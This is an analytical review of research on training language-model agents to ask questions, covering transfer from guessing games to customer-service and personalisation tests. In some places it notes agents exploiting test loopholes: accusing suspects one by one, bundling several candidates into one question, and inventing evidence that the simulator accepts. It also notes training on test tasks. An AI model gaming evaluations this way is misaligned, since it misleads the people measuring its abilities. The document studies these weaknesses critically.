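Auzina and colleagues also changed the model that answers the 4B agents' questions. CIA won 35.65% of games with the model used in training, 37.64% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 31.18% with Qwen3-235B. They conclude that CIA doesn't depend on peculiarities of the model used in training. CIA's success rate did hold up well, but the agent trained only by imitation did better with both new models than with the original one. With Qwen3-235B, which also plays the customer in the service test, CIA's lead over that agent fell from 22 points to 14. The comparison didn't include StarPO.

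### Guess My City

In Guess My City, CIA led by about 7 of the 185 cities at 1.7B and 23 at 4B. The gap narrowed when the agents had several attempts. Auzina and colleagues suggest this is because few cities remain once an agent knows the country. The agent trained only by imitation also did well, which they take as a sign that the task closely resembles Twenty Questions.

In a sample game, the hidden city was Ujjain, in central India. CIA found it in 9 turns, while the other two 4B agents needed 16. The StarPO agent learned at turn 3 that the city was in India, then went through ten states one at a time. After it asked about Kerala, the simulated user mentioned that the city was in central India, near the Kshipra river. The agent ignored this and asked about five more states before it reached the right one.

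CIA asked early on whether the city was a religious centre, and it tried three wrong states. When a reply mentioned the Kumbh Mela festival and the Mahakaleshwar temple, it immediately asked about Ujjain. The agent used a detail it hadn't asked for, which it could not do in a game where the only answers are "yes" and "no". This is some of the best evidence in the published conversations that a useful skill carried over.

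However, CIA's nine questions were all yes-or-no, as in the training game, even though the instructions allow open questions and give examples, such as what kind of landmarks the city is known for.

### Murder Mystery

CIA had its largest leads over StarPO in Murder Mystery, but the test has only 50 cases, so the 28.5-point lead at 4B is a difference of about 14 cases. The 4B agents' scores quickly levelled off as they were given more attempts. Auzina and colleagues attribute this to the small number of suspects and consider the single-attempt score a better measure of reasoning.

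Even that score has a weakness, because an agent loses only a turn when it makes a wrong accusation. The agent is told that stating a conclusion ends the game, but the simulator is told to let the investigation continue after a wrong accusation. With at most five suspects and 20 turns, an agent could win by accusing the suspects one by one. Auzina and colleagues don't report how often the agents made wrong accusations, so some of CIA's lead could come from accusing more readily.

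The agent can also take several actions in one turn, although it is instructed to take only one. In a sample case about a poisoned landlord, CIA's first message was a plan to examine the study and then review the accounts of the suspects and witnesses. The simulator acted on the whole plan at once and returned physical evidence and statements from all five people. The StarPO agent's first message covered only the study.

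Both agents identified the housekeeper at turn 5, and the agent trained only by imitation did so at turn 7. During the game, the StarPO agent invented a rival trader whose name supposedly appeared in the victim's journal, and the simulator added him to the story. Success in this game is therefore an imperfect measure of how well an agent gathers evidence.

### Customer service

In customer service, CIA led by about 10 of the 200 problems at 1.7B and 22 at 4B. Unlike in Guess My City, the gap widened with more attempts. CIA therefore succeeded more often on a single attempt and also solved more of the problems at least once.

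Auzina and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign of better information-seeking. But an agent that proposes more varied causes would also produce a wider gap, because each new attempt gives it more chances to name the right one.

Their three sample conversations about a vibrating car show how the 4B agents differed. The hidden fault is a worn engine mount.

| Agent | Turns on the car and its symptoms | Turns on particular parts or fluids | Result |
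|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1–4 | 5–10 | Found the fault at turn 10 |
| Imitation only | 1–8 | 9–16 | Found the fault at turn 16 |
| StarPO | 1–20, including 17 on the make and model | None | Failed |

At turn 4, CIA asked whether the shaking came from the engine, and the customer confirmed it. CIA then worked through possible causes, often naming two or more in a turn, such as the airflow sensor or air filter, then the clutch or torque converter. The agent trained only by imitation started on possible causes later and named one part at a time. CIA saved six turns, four by starting on the parts earlier and two by getting through them faster.

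Auzina and colleagues describe CIA as adjusting its questions to the customer's replies. Its move from the engine in general to particular parts fits this description, but its later questions fit less well. When the customer said they hadn't checked for error codes, looked at the spark plugs or replaced the fuel filter, CIA moved on to the next part. A mechanic would probably have followed up at least one of these replies, and CIA's instructions allow it to suggest checks.

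The StarPO agent acted as if the car were the secret word. It also named candidates in pairs, such as a Honda Fit or Pilot, so naming several candidates does not help when they are the wrong kind of thing. The simulated customer made the problem worse by contradicting itself about the car's make.

Auzina and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate differences between the agents. One conversation per agent can't show how often each behaviour occurs, or how many of StarPO's other failures involved a contradictory customer.

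### Personalisation

Auzina and colleagues report that CIA improved on existing methods by up to 15% in the personalisation test, but don't say what the 15% is a percentage of. If it is relative to another agent's average rating on the judge's 10-point scale, a rise from 6 to 6.9 would match it. If it means 15 points on a chart rescaled to 0–100, the improvement would be about 1.4 or 1.5 points on the judge's scale.

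The "existing methods" are the other two agents trained on Twenty Questions. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained specifically for personalisation, such as the one Andukuri and colleagues developed in STaR-GATE. "Up to" means 15% is the largest improvement, so the smallest could be much lower.

### What might have carried over

Auzina and colleagues conclude that agents trained with the belief-change reward learn a "task-agnostic ability to efficiently interact and navigate uncertainty". In a summary for general readers on the ICML website, they write that the skill transfers to unseen tasks like customer service. If so, CIA should ask more informative questions even where the tricks of the original game don't work.

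CIA often names several candidates in one question, which could explain much of its lead in customer service without any such ability. The simulated customer ends the conversation if the agent names the underlying fault, so a question that covers two parts has two chances of success. Auzina and colleagues check that the agent asks only one question per turn, which should prevent it from bundling unrelated questions, but asking whether the engine mount or engine block is damaged still counts as one question.

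Guess My City is better evidence for a general skill, because an automatic check is meant to stop agents from proposing several cities at once. The check is imperfect, since CIA named Varanasi, Delhi and Kolkata as examples in a single question in the Ujjain game. But its winning question named only Ujjain, and the 4B agent led StarPO by 12.6 points across the test, so naming several cities is unlikely to explain the 4B agent's whole lead. The 1.7B agent led by only 3.6 points, which is much weaker evidence.

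Auzina and colleagues also tracked how quickly each agent's belief in the secret word grew during games of Twenty Questions. Among the 4B agents, it grew fastest for CIA. They observed no difference among the 1.7B agents, although CIA's win rate was about 8 percentage points higher than StarPO's. The smaller CIA agent may have improved mainly by naming more candidates, since that can win a game without first making the agent more confident in the right word.

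The candidate-naming explanation is harder to apply to personalisation. The agent has three questions and then has to write advice, and no single word ends the conversation, so it can't win by listing possibilities. CIA's higher rating must come from something else, possibly better questions.

Another possible explanation is that CIA was better at following the instructions. The prompt for this test rules out yes-or-no questions. In the sample conversations about Keshav's budget, CIA asked none and the agent trained only by imitation asked one, while the StarPO agent's three questions were all yes-or-no or either-or. CIA may therefore have scored higher because its training did less damage to the original model's ability to follow instructions.

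Such damage is plausible because all three agents learned from 8,918 of Gemini's yes-or-no questions before reinforcement learning. The original Qwen3 models did not, so they might ask open questions more readily. Auzina and colleagues tested the original models on Twenty Questions, but not on customer service or personalisation. CIA could therefore beat StarPO on these tasks and still do worse than the original model.

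*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) shows why this comparison matters. Sin, Feng and colleagues trained three models that read both images and text on tasks with a hidden answer, such as lifting cups to find a red cylinder. They then tested the models on three benchmarks, two of which were not used in training. On average, models trained with an outcome reward were less accurate than the original models. If StarPO training also made models worse at customer service, part of CIA's lead would come from that decline.

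The service and personalisation tests also lack a comparison with a much larger model. CIA beat two such models at Twenty Questions, which it had been trained on, but a large model with more knowledge of cars could easily do better at diagnosing car problems. The published results therefore show only that, after training on the same game, agents trained with the belief-change reward did better on these tasks than agents trained with StarPO. They don't establish that training on the game makes a model better at customer service or personalisation.

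Auzina and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs reference answers during training, which some fields may not have, and that they don't yet know how broadly it applies beyond information-seeking. They leave open whether the probability of one fixed answer reflects a model's beliefs in more subjective tasks, which is a particular concern for personalisation.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

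The simplest missing control is to run the original Qwen3 models on the same customer-service and personalisation tests. If CIA scored higher than the original models, training on the game would have helped. If the original models scored between CIA and StarPO, CIA's belief-change reward would have raised scores and StarPO would have lowered them. Auzina and colleagues trained their agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a fair comparison would keep it off. Running the original models with it on would show whether a developer could get the same improvement without training.

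Outsiders could run this test because both 4B agents are public. The model page for CIA, *∆Belief-RL Post-trained Model*, repeats the description of general information-seeking strategies. The page for the comparison agent, *20 Questions StarPO*, confirms that the agent's reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained model. Comparing that model with the original Qwen3-4B would show how much imitation training alone changed the results.

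Researchers could test the effect of naming several candidates by adding the check from Guess My City to the customer-service test, so that a turn proposing more than one cause can't succeed. They could also count each part the agent names as a separate turn. If CIA kept its 11-point lead after either change, naming several candidates could not be the main cause of that lead. A second judge, like the one Tajwar and colleagues used to filter their training conversations, could apply the stricter rule to conversations that Auzina and colleagues have already collected. New conversations would still be better, because an agent that fails under the stricter rule at turn 10 might have found the fault by turn 15 if the conversation had continued.

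Another test, which would take more resources, is to train new CIA and StarPO agents with a judge that ends the game only when the agent directly guesses a single word. Neither agent would then gain by packing examples into its questions. If CIA still led by as much in customer service, the case for a general skill would be much stronger. Training several agents with each reward would also show whether a lead as small as 5 points at 1.7B could arise by chance.

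For personalisation, researchers need to separate the effect of an agent's questions from the effect of its writing. They could have the same untrained model write all the final advice, using each agent's conversations with the simulated user. If the advice based on CIA's conversations were rated higher, that would mean CIA had obtained more useful information. Researchers could also have all the agents choose from a fixed list of open questions. If CIA's lead then disappeared, it would have come from asking open questions rather than from CIA's choice of what to ask about.

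Sin and colleagues show a more direct way to find out what training has changed. In their tasks, a program tracks which answers are still possible after each observation. If the agent has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, two possibilities remain. They trained models with a reward based on this calculation, which encourages an agent to keep looking while several answers remain and to answer once only one does. The trained models outperformed the originals in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

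When they answered, the trained agents had enough evidence to determine the answer in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes on the three benchmarks, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% for the original models. But each step added about as much evidence as before training, and with the same amount of evidence the trained agents were no more accurate. They had learned to wait longer before answering, not to choose more informative steps, and this could not have been inferred from a higher success rate alone.

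A similar analysis would work for a diagnosis test with a fixed list of faults and known symptoms for each. After every reply, a program could count the faults still possible. If CIA's questions ruled out more faults per turn than StarPO's or the original model's, CIA would have learned to ask better questions. If they ruled out no more, but CIA reached the right fault sooner by naming several of the remaining faults at once, its advantage would come from that habit, which it learned in the game.

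## Transfer between other training environments and service tests

Auzina and colleagues trained their agents on a single game, so their results can't show how common transfer to service work is. Other researchers have trained agents on puzzles, simulated shops, household chores and customer support, then tested them on something else. Agents almost always improve by a large amount on the training task, but their scores on other tasks have risen by as much as 20 points and fallen by almost as much.

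Part of this variation comes from how similar the test is to the training. Near transfer is a gain on a test that resembles the training, such as a second online shop with similar requests, while far transfer is a gain on a test with a different subject, tools and demands. Many tests, including the diagnosis conversation, fall in between.

### Training on nine kinds of task and testing on a tenth

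Tajwar and colleagues built ten groups of tasks for a training method called PAPRIKA. A language model gives the feedback in four of them: customer service, Twenty Questions, Guess My City and Murder Mystery. A program gives it in the other six, which include Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper and a "bandit" task, in which the agent presses coloured buttons 20 times and then has to name the one that gives a reward most often.

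The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each training task at least 20 times. The model first learned to imitate its own successful attempts. Then, for each task, they trained it to favour its quickest success over a worse attempt, so the training signal rewarded success in few turns. The model learned from a fixed collection of about 22,500 attempts, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it would have generated new ones as it improved.

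Training on all ten groups raised the model's average success rate by 47% of its original value, but that figure covers only the kinds of task it trained on. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained other copies of the model on nine groups each and tested each copy on the remaining group. Success on the bandit task rose from 42.25% to 62.25% in the copy that hadn't trained on it. That test used only one bandit scenario, repeated 100 times with different payout rates. Success also rose in the other groups they charted, though barely in Mastermind, where the agent deduces a four-digit code.

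Tajwar and colleagues show customer-service scores only in charts, so the exact gain can't be compared with the results of the guessing-game study. The customer-service test is fairly similar in form to the other training tasks, because an agent that skipped customer service in training would still have practised three other conversations with a hidden answer. The test also isn't hard, since the Llama model solved 96% of the customer-service training problems at least once in 20 attempts before any training. Training could therefore make few new problems solvable, and could mainly make success quicker and more frequent.

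To check whether any practice at long conversations would have the same effect, Tajwar and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 100,000 real conversations between people and GPT-4. Its scores fell in every group of tasks. They suggest that those conversations reward coherent replies more than gathering information, although the training may simply have damaged the model. PAPRIKA caused no noticeable loss on six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

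These results give some support to the idea of a general skill at finding things out. But the researchers didn't compare training on nine groups with training on one or two, so they can't show how much of the transfer came from the variety in training.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 agents, each in a single environment. The environments were WebShop, BabyAI, ALFWorld, a search-engine quiz called SearchQA and a Minecraft crafting game called TextCraft. WebShop and BabyAI gave partial credit, while the other three rewarded only complete success.

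On average, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points in the environment where it trained, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41. In the other four environments, they gained an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

Some individual scores changed much more than these averages. After training on SearchQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues found a plausible reason in the records of its attempts. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the important details and picked them out of the results. That skill is useful in any task with a search box, but ALFWorld has none, and the same agent's score there fell from 26.6 to 16.8.

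Training in several environments helped with those environments. When the larger model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 it reached by training there alone, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. This is useful to a developer who knows which jobs the agent will do, because training it for one job need not erase what it learned for another.

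The benefit for unfamiliar environments was less dependable. Agents that trained in WebShop and then in one other environment gained 10 to 16 points in TextCraft. However, an agent that trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, lower than after TextCraft alone (38.3) and lower than before any training (28.6). Training in BabyAI and then in SearchQA gave a TextCraft score about 16 points higher than training in the reverse order.

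*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), found worse transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The model initially almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised its success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 points, but all 12 scores in other environments fell, by 4.4 points on average.

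The two studies even found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6 to 34.3, but lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' model from 38.3 to 30.5. The studies used different models, preparation and scoring, and any of these could explain the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that training in one environment will be harmless elsewhere, even if it was harmless for another model.

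### Training on customer support

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on customer support, unlike the environments above, which have no customer to serve. Their environment, Corecraft, simulates an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. In one task, the agent has to check whether the parts in an order are compatible, find that the case doesn't fit the motherboard, recommend another case and calculate the new total.

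For each task, experts listed what a good answer should contain. A language model checks the agent's final answer against the list, and the reward is the share of items the answer meets. The test counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every item.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. The model made one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 new Corecraft tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and its score on the retail section of τ²-Bench rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

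The retail result is near transfer, because in both settings the agent works for an online shop, looks up orders and products, applies company rules and handles returns. The second shop has different records and tools, so to improve there the agent must have learned something besides the details of the first. The result doesn't show that practice at a game would prepare an agent for the same work.

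A test called Toolathlon provides evidence of farther transfer. Its 108 tasks use 32 applications and include managing computer servers and grading coursework. The model's success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. The gain in success rate is almost as large as the one in retail, although Toolathlon's subjects are much less similar to Corecraft's. The tasks share some demands with Corecraft, such as long sequences of tool calls, and 11 of them concern online shops. Mehta and colleagues believe the gains were broadest where the work had a similar structure, but their breakdown by subject gives scores only for the trained model, so it doesn't show where the improvement occurred.

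All the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments and therefore benefits if customers believe that realistic ones produce better agents. They conclude that the quality, variety and realism of Corecraft probably explain the transfer. Their experiment used one model and one environment, with no simplified version for comparison, so it shows that the training helped this model but not that realism was the reason. They list such a comparison as future work.

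### When the agent has already seen the test

A gain on a similar test is evidence of near transfer only if the test tasks are new to the agent. An agent that trained on the same tasks may do well by remembering which flight to change or which refund to refuse. Researchers call this overlap "leakage". It can happen when developers train an agent on a public test and then report its score on the same test, or on a later version that reuses the tasks.

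Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to serve a simulated customer. They first trained the models to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations, then used GRPO to train them on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts because they found it hindered learning to use the tools.

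The largest model's success rate on τ-bench rose from 47.6% to 72.6% on retail tasks and from 18.5% to 46.5% on airline tasks. But τ-bench itself has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so Zhao and colleagues appear to have trained on the entire test. The gains show that the model got better at those 165 tasks, but they are weak evidence of how well it would serve a new customer, even at the same business. The retail and airline sections of τ²-Bench have a similar problem because they keep the same two businesses and change some of the tools, rules and scoring.

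The phone-company section of τ²-Bench is a better test of transfer because it has a different business and a customer who can act.

| Model size | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 19.1% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| 14B | 29.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% |
| 32B | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

Reinforcement learning added between 9 and 13 points to the models' scores after imitation, but the whole procedure left them only about 3 points above the original models. Imitation had made every model worse at the unfamiliar job, and most of the later improvement only made up for that loss. The agents trained on Twenty Questions also began with imitation, so some of their apparent progress could be a similar recovery.

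Even the 3-point gain is uncertain. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retested the published 8-billion-parameter agent on phone-company tasks. The agent completed 7.5% of them, while the original Qwen3 model of the same size completed 20.0%. The scores imply that there were 40 tasks, so the difference is only five, and each agent attempted each task once. This result gives little reason to expect a benefit from the training, though it doesn't establish that the training did harm.

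Zhao and colleagues also tested their agents on BFCL-V3 Multi Turn, a set of tasks that require calling software tools over several turns. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 19.6% to 28.4%. Imitating 2,000 varied conversations had already raised it to 26.0%, and a version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 19.3%, slightly below the original model. Most of the transfer therefore came from the conversations, and little of it from the reward.

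Hu and colleagues disclose an overlap between their training and test tasks. Their method creates new conversations to fill gaps in the existing training material and trains the model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ-bench's airline tasks rose from 14% to 44%, in what they call a "seen-task, transductive setting". A transductive method can use the test cases themselves during training, often without their answers, so the 30-point gain doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar airline requests. They still include the airline score in their averages, so readers who look only at the overall gain won't see this limitation.

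### Training with several kinds of simulated user

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separated training and test environments more clearly. It used eight environments, each built around a simulated user. Qwen3 models trained in five of them, where they planned travel, uncovered the twist in a story, worked out a rule for numbers, tried to persuade the user and handled τ-bench requests. The researchers reserved the other three for testing, where the models had to clarify a vague request, guess what the user was thinking of, or answer questions with a search engine.

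The agents first imitated conversations by GPT-4o. They then trained with a version of GRPO in which each environment awards points for progress during the conversation. In the most successful version, points count for less the later they are earned, and every turn receives the same share of the credit. An agent that works out at turn 3 what a traveller wants therefore scores higher than one that does so at turn 9.

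The 4-billion-parameter model improved considerably in the environments it was trained on. Its travel score rose from 14% to 51%. It was also trained on 500 τ-bench tasks, and its success rate on a separate set of 165 rose from 3.6% to 20.0%. Because those test tasks came from a familiar environment, the τ-bench gain is weaker evidence of transfer than results from the environments held out of training.

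The gains were smaller in the reserved environments. The model guessed what the user was thinking of in 61.0% of cases, up from 48.8%, or five more out of 41. It correctly answered one more of the 125 search questions. Its average score in the environment with vague requests, which uses a different scale, rose from 1.74 to 1.81. Of the three, the guessing environment is most like the training, in which the model also had to question someone who knew the answer, to uncover the twist in a story.

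How the reward was computed also affected transfer. When Qian and colleagues trained the same model in the same five environments but summed the points without discounting late ones, its guessing score was no better than before training. Another formula lowered the score to 46.3%. With only 41 cases, small differences could be chance, but the results suggest that knowing the training environments isn't enough to predict transfer.

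The researchers also replaced the simulated user with people in the guessing environment. The trained 4-billion-parameter agent did better with people, at 78.0%, because they gave more helpful hints. An untrained agent might have benefited from the hints too, but the researchers didn't test one with people.

### Gains in training and elsewhere

Unless otherwise noted, the table gives gains in percentage points over the model before the training being tested. For Liu and colleagues, the starting point is the model after imitation training.

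| Study | Model | Training | Reward | Gain in the training setting | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Ten groups of tasks, or nine for the transfer test | Success in few turns | 47% of the original success rate, over all ten groups | +20.0 on the bandit task |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | One of five environments | Task success or partial credit | +51 and +41 on average | +3.3 and +3.4 on average |
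| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | One of four environments | Task success | +36 on average | −4.4 on average |
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6, 357B | Simulated support for a computer-parts shop | Share of listed criteria met | +11.4 | +7.4 on τ²-Bench retail; +6.8 on Toolathlon |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B | τ-bench retail and airline | Task completed | +25.0 and +28.0, apparently on the training tasks | +3.5 on phone-company tasks |
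| Qian and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | Five environments with a simulated user | Points for progress, worth more when early | +16.4 on τ-bench tasks | +12.2 on guessing; +0.8 on search |

Agents trained on service tasks showed the clearest gains in service work. No study in the table trained an agent only on games and then measured its progress on a customer-service test with tools and company rules. The belief-change agents' leads in the diagnosis test don't fill this gap, because they were measured against another trained agent.

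Larger models may also transfer more easily. GLM 4.6 has far more parameters than any other model in the table and improved on every outside test that Mehta and colleagues report. But its training also used the most varied tools and was the closest to a real job, so its size may not explain the improvement. Size made little difference among the smaller models. The two that Xi and colleagues trained had almost identical average gains in unfamiliar environments.

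### Dependence on a menu of actions

Xi and colleagues found the worst result with the 7-billion-parameter model trained in BabyAI. The model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. At every step, BabyAI lists the currently possible actions, such as turning left or going to a red ball. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on this list and lost some of its ability to plan over many steps. It then failed to produce valid actions in an environment without such a list.

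If this were right, it would matter for customer service, because a developer might train an agent on a screen that offers five permitted replies, then deploy it where it has to decide for itself what to ask. However, one result in the same study doesn't fit. The 3-billion-parameter model also trained with the menu, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

A student project at Stanford tested the explanation directly. The students trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in BabyAI with the same data and settings. One copy saw the menu at every turn, while the other saw only a few general examples of how to write an action. Both improved by about the same amount in BabyAI, from 0.273 to 0.321 with the menu and 0.323 without it. In ALFWorld, both scored 0.013, the same as the untrained model.

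The students then took the menu away during the BabyAI test. The agent that had trained with it scored 0.273 and the other 0.281, compared with 0.188 for the untrained model, so neither depended entirely on the menu. They also added a BabyAI-style menu to ALFWorld, and the scores there stayed at 0.013. From the agents' attempts, the students concluded that training had taught the agents a habit of going to the nearest plausible object. This works in BabyAI but not in ALFWorld, where the agent may have to find an object, change it and put it somewhere else.

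The experiment is good evidence that the menu isn't needed for the gain in BabyAI, but weaker evidence about the cause of negative transfer. The untrained model succeeded in only about one of the 80 ALFWorld games, so its score had almost no room to fall. The students also didn't test WebShop or the 7-billion-parameter model, where the large drop occurred, and they trained only one agent for each condition. Their agents gained about 5 points in BabyAI, while those of Xi and colleagues gained more than 20, so the students could have missed a dependence that develops later in training.

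The students' explanation may also apply to the StarPO agent that kept asking about the make of a vibrating car, since it too carried on with a routine from its training.

### What makes a training environment useful

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that could predict how well an agent keeps its other skills, and two seemed to matter. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. The other is how much planning the task requires, which they measured by the average number of steps an agent took, counting every failure as the maximum of 50.

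| Training environment | Characters per step | Average steps | Average change in the other three environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Realism didn't explain the results. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than training in a simulated shop or household. This conflicts with Mehta and colleagues' emphasis on realism, though neither study varied realism while holding everything else constant.

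Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as indicative. The difference in planning between ALFWorld and SciWorld is only 1.5 steps. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation, that agents lose more in other environments when they learn more in their own. The ALFWorld agent gained most in its own environment and the SciWorld agent gained least. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained 68 points in Sokoban. It still ranked above the ALFWorld and WebShop agents in other environments, so the amount of learning can't be the whole explanation.

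They then changed one of the properties directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall was blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. The task stayed the same. These agents' total score in other environments was higher than that of agents trained on the original text, by 7.0% after ALFWorld training, 33.4% after WebShop training and 5.7% after Sokoban training.

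This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the text without changing the goals or rewards. But the extra text mostly made scores in other environments fall less, and only one of the nine ended up higher than before reinforcement learning. The agents may also have benefited from learning to ignore distractions, which isn't quite the same as benefiting from richer information.

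Twenty Questions looks like a poor training environment on these measures because its replies are one word long and its games are short. Customers ramble, add irrelevant details and answer in full sentences, so a version in which the other player did any of these things might prepare an agent better. No one has compared the two versions.

Preparing a model by having it imitate examples also affects transfer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, imitation protected skills that appeared in the examples and weakened others. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the imitation stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it, because the examples had included WebShop. The examples did not include Sokoban, and after WebShop training the Sokoban score rose slightly without imitation, from 12.5% to 12.8%, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Zhao and colleagues' phone-company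 results fit this pattern, since their models got worse at an unfamiliar job after imitating conversations about other subjects.

Auzina and colleagues' agents imitated only games of Twenty Questions and trained with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning before each action during training helped a lot to preserve skills in other environments, even when it made no difference in the training environment. Both choices could have made the Twenty Questions agents worse at customer service, whichever reward they trained with.

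## Rewarding task success alone or adding the user's preferences

Most of the agents in the previous section were rewarded for completing a task. A support representative also has to suit the customer's preferences, avoid needless questions and keep the company's costs down. Training for task success alone encourages these things only when they help with the task. Developers can add a term to the reward for each extra aim, but they must then decide how much weight to give each one.

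### A reward with three terms

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of task. In coding tasks, it had to find which functions in a software project needed changing to fix a fault. In research tasks, it searched a collection of documents for the answer to a difficult question.

A language model first made the requests vague, cutting the average coding request from about 194 words to 11. The agent could ask a simulated user for the missing details. Each user had one of 20 preferences about how the agent should ask. For example, one user answered only multiple-choice questions and another disliked any questions. Sun and colleagues trained the agent with 12 of the preferences and kept the other 8 for testing.

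The reward for a conversation is

R = R_Prod + R_Proact + R_Pers.

R_Prod scores the agent's performance on the task. R_Proact depends on how much effort the agent's questions require from the user. A question is low-effort if the full request contains the answer, medium-effort if the user can only reply "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

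R_Pers adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is 0.1 for each long-winded question to a user who likes short ones, but 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions. Simple rules check six of the preferences, and a language model judges most of the others.

Suppose the agent solves a task for the user who likes short questions, but asks two long ones, one of them medium-effort. Its reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. It would have earned 1.1 if it had asked one short, low-effort question.

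Training then limits each total to between 0 and 1, so the 1.1 counts as 1. The bonuses therefore matter only when the agent solves part of the task or has a penalty to offset. Penalties can also cancel the whole reward for solving the task. For example, one user wants at least three questions, and the agent loses a full point for each one it falls short, so it scores 0 if it solves the task after asking only one. The formula has no explicit weights, but the sizes of the bonuses and penalties have the same effect.

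Sun and colleagues chose these sizes by experiment. With no bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per conversation, of which 51% were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, of which 90% were good. With both penalties and bonuses, the agent asked 1.10 questions, of which 93% were good.

### Training on task success alone

Sun and colleagues trained other copies of the model without one or both of the extra terms to see what each term contributed. In the table, "low effort" is the share of conversations that demanded little of the user, and "preference" is the share that respected the user's preference.

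| Reward | Coding: task score | Coding: low effort | Coding: preference | Research: task score | Research: low effort | Research: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| Task and question effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
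| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training on task success alone improved the coding score by 18 points, but the agent respected users' preferences less often than before training. The drop was 12 points in coding and 17 in research. Training with all three reward terms improved every measure, and the task scores were within about a point of those from training on task success alone.

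The extra aims conflicted more with each other than with the task. In coding, the agent trained with the question-effort term but no preference term respected preferences only 47% of the time, less often than the agent trained on task success alone. The agent trained with the preference term but no question-effort term did best on preferences and worst on effort.

The preference scores cover only conversations in which the agent asked at least one question. The untrained model asked a question in about half of the vague coding tasks, while the agent trained with all three terms did so in all of them. The scores therefore cover different sets of conversations, which could account for some of the differences in score.

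### Unseen preferences and other simulated users

The eight preferences kept for testing include questions in Italian, questions without commas, and questions that contain a joke. All eight concern the form of a question, and the user states the preference to the agent. The test therefore measures whether an agent can follow new style instructions, which is easier than working out what someone likes.

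The average score on these preferences rose throughout training when the reward included all three terms. Without the preference term, it rose at first and then fell after about 100 of the 200 training steps. One user wanted questions in JSON, a structured data format, and the agent trained without the preference term went from about 100% compliance to 30%. Sun and colleagues present the decline as evidence against training for task success alone, although this agent's reward still included the question-effort term.

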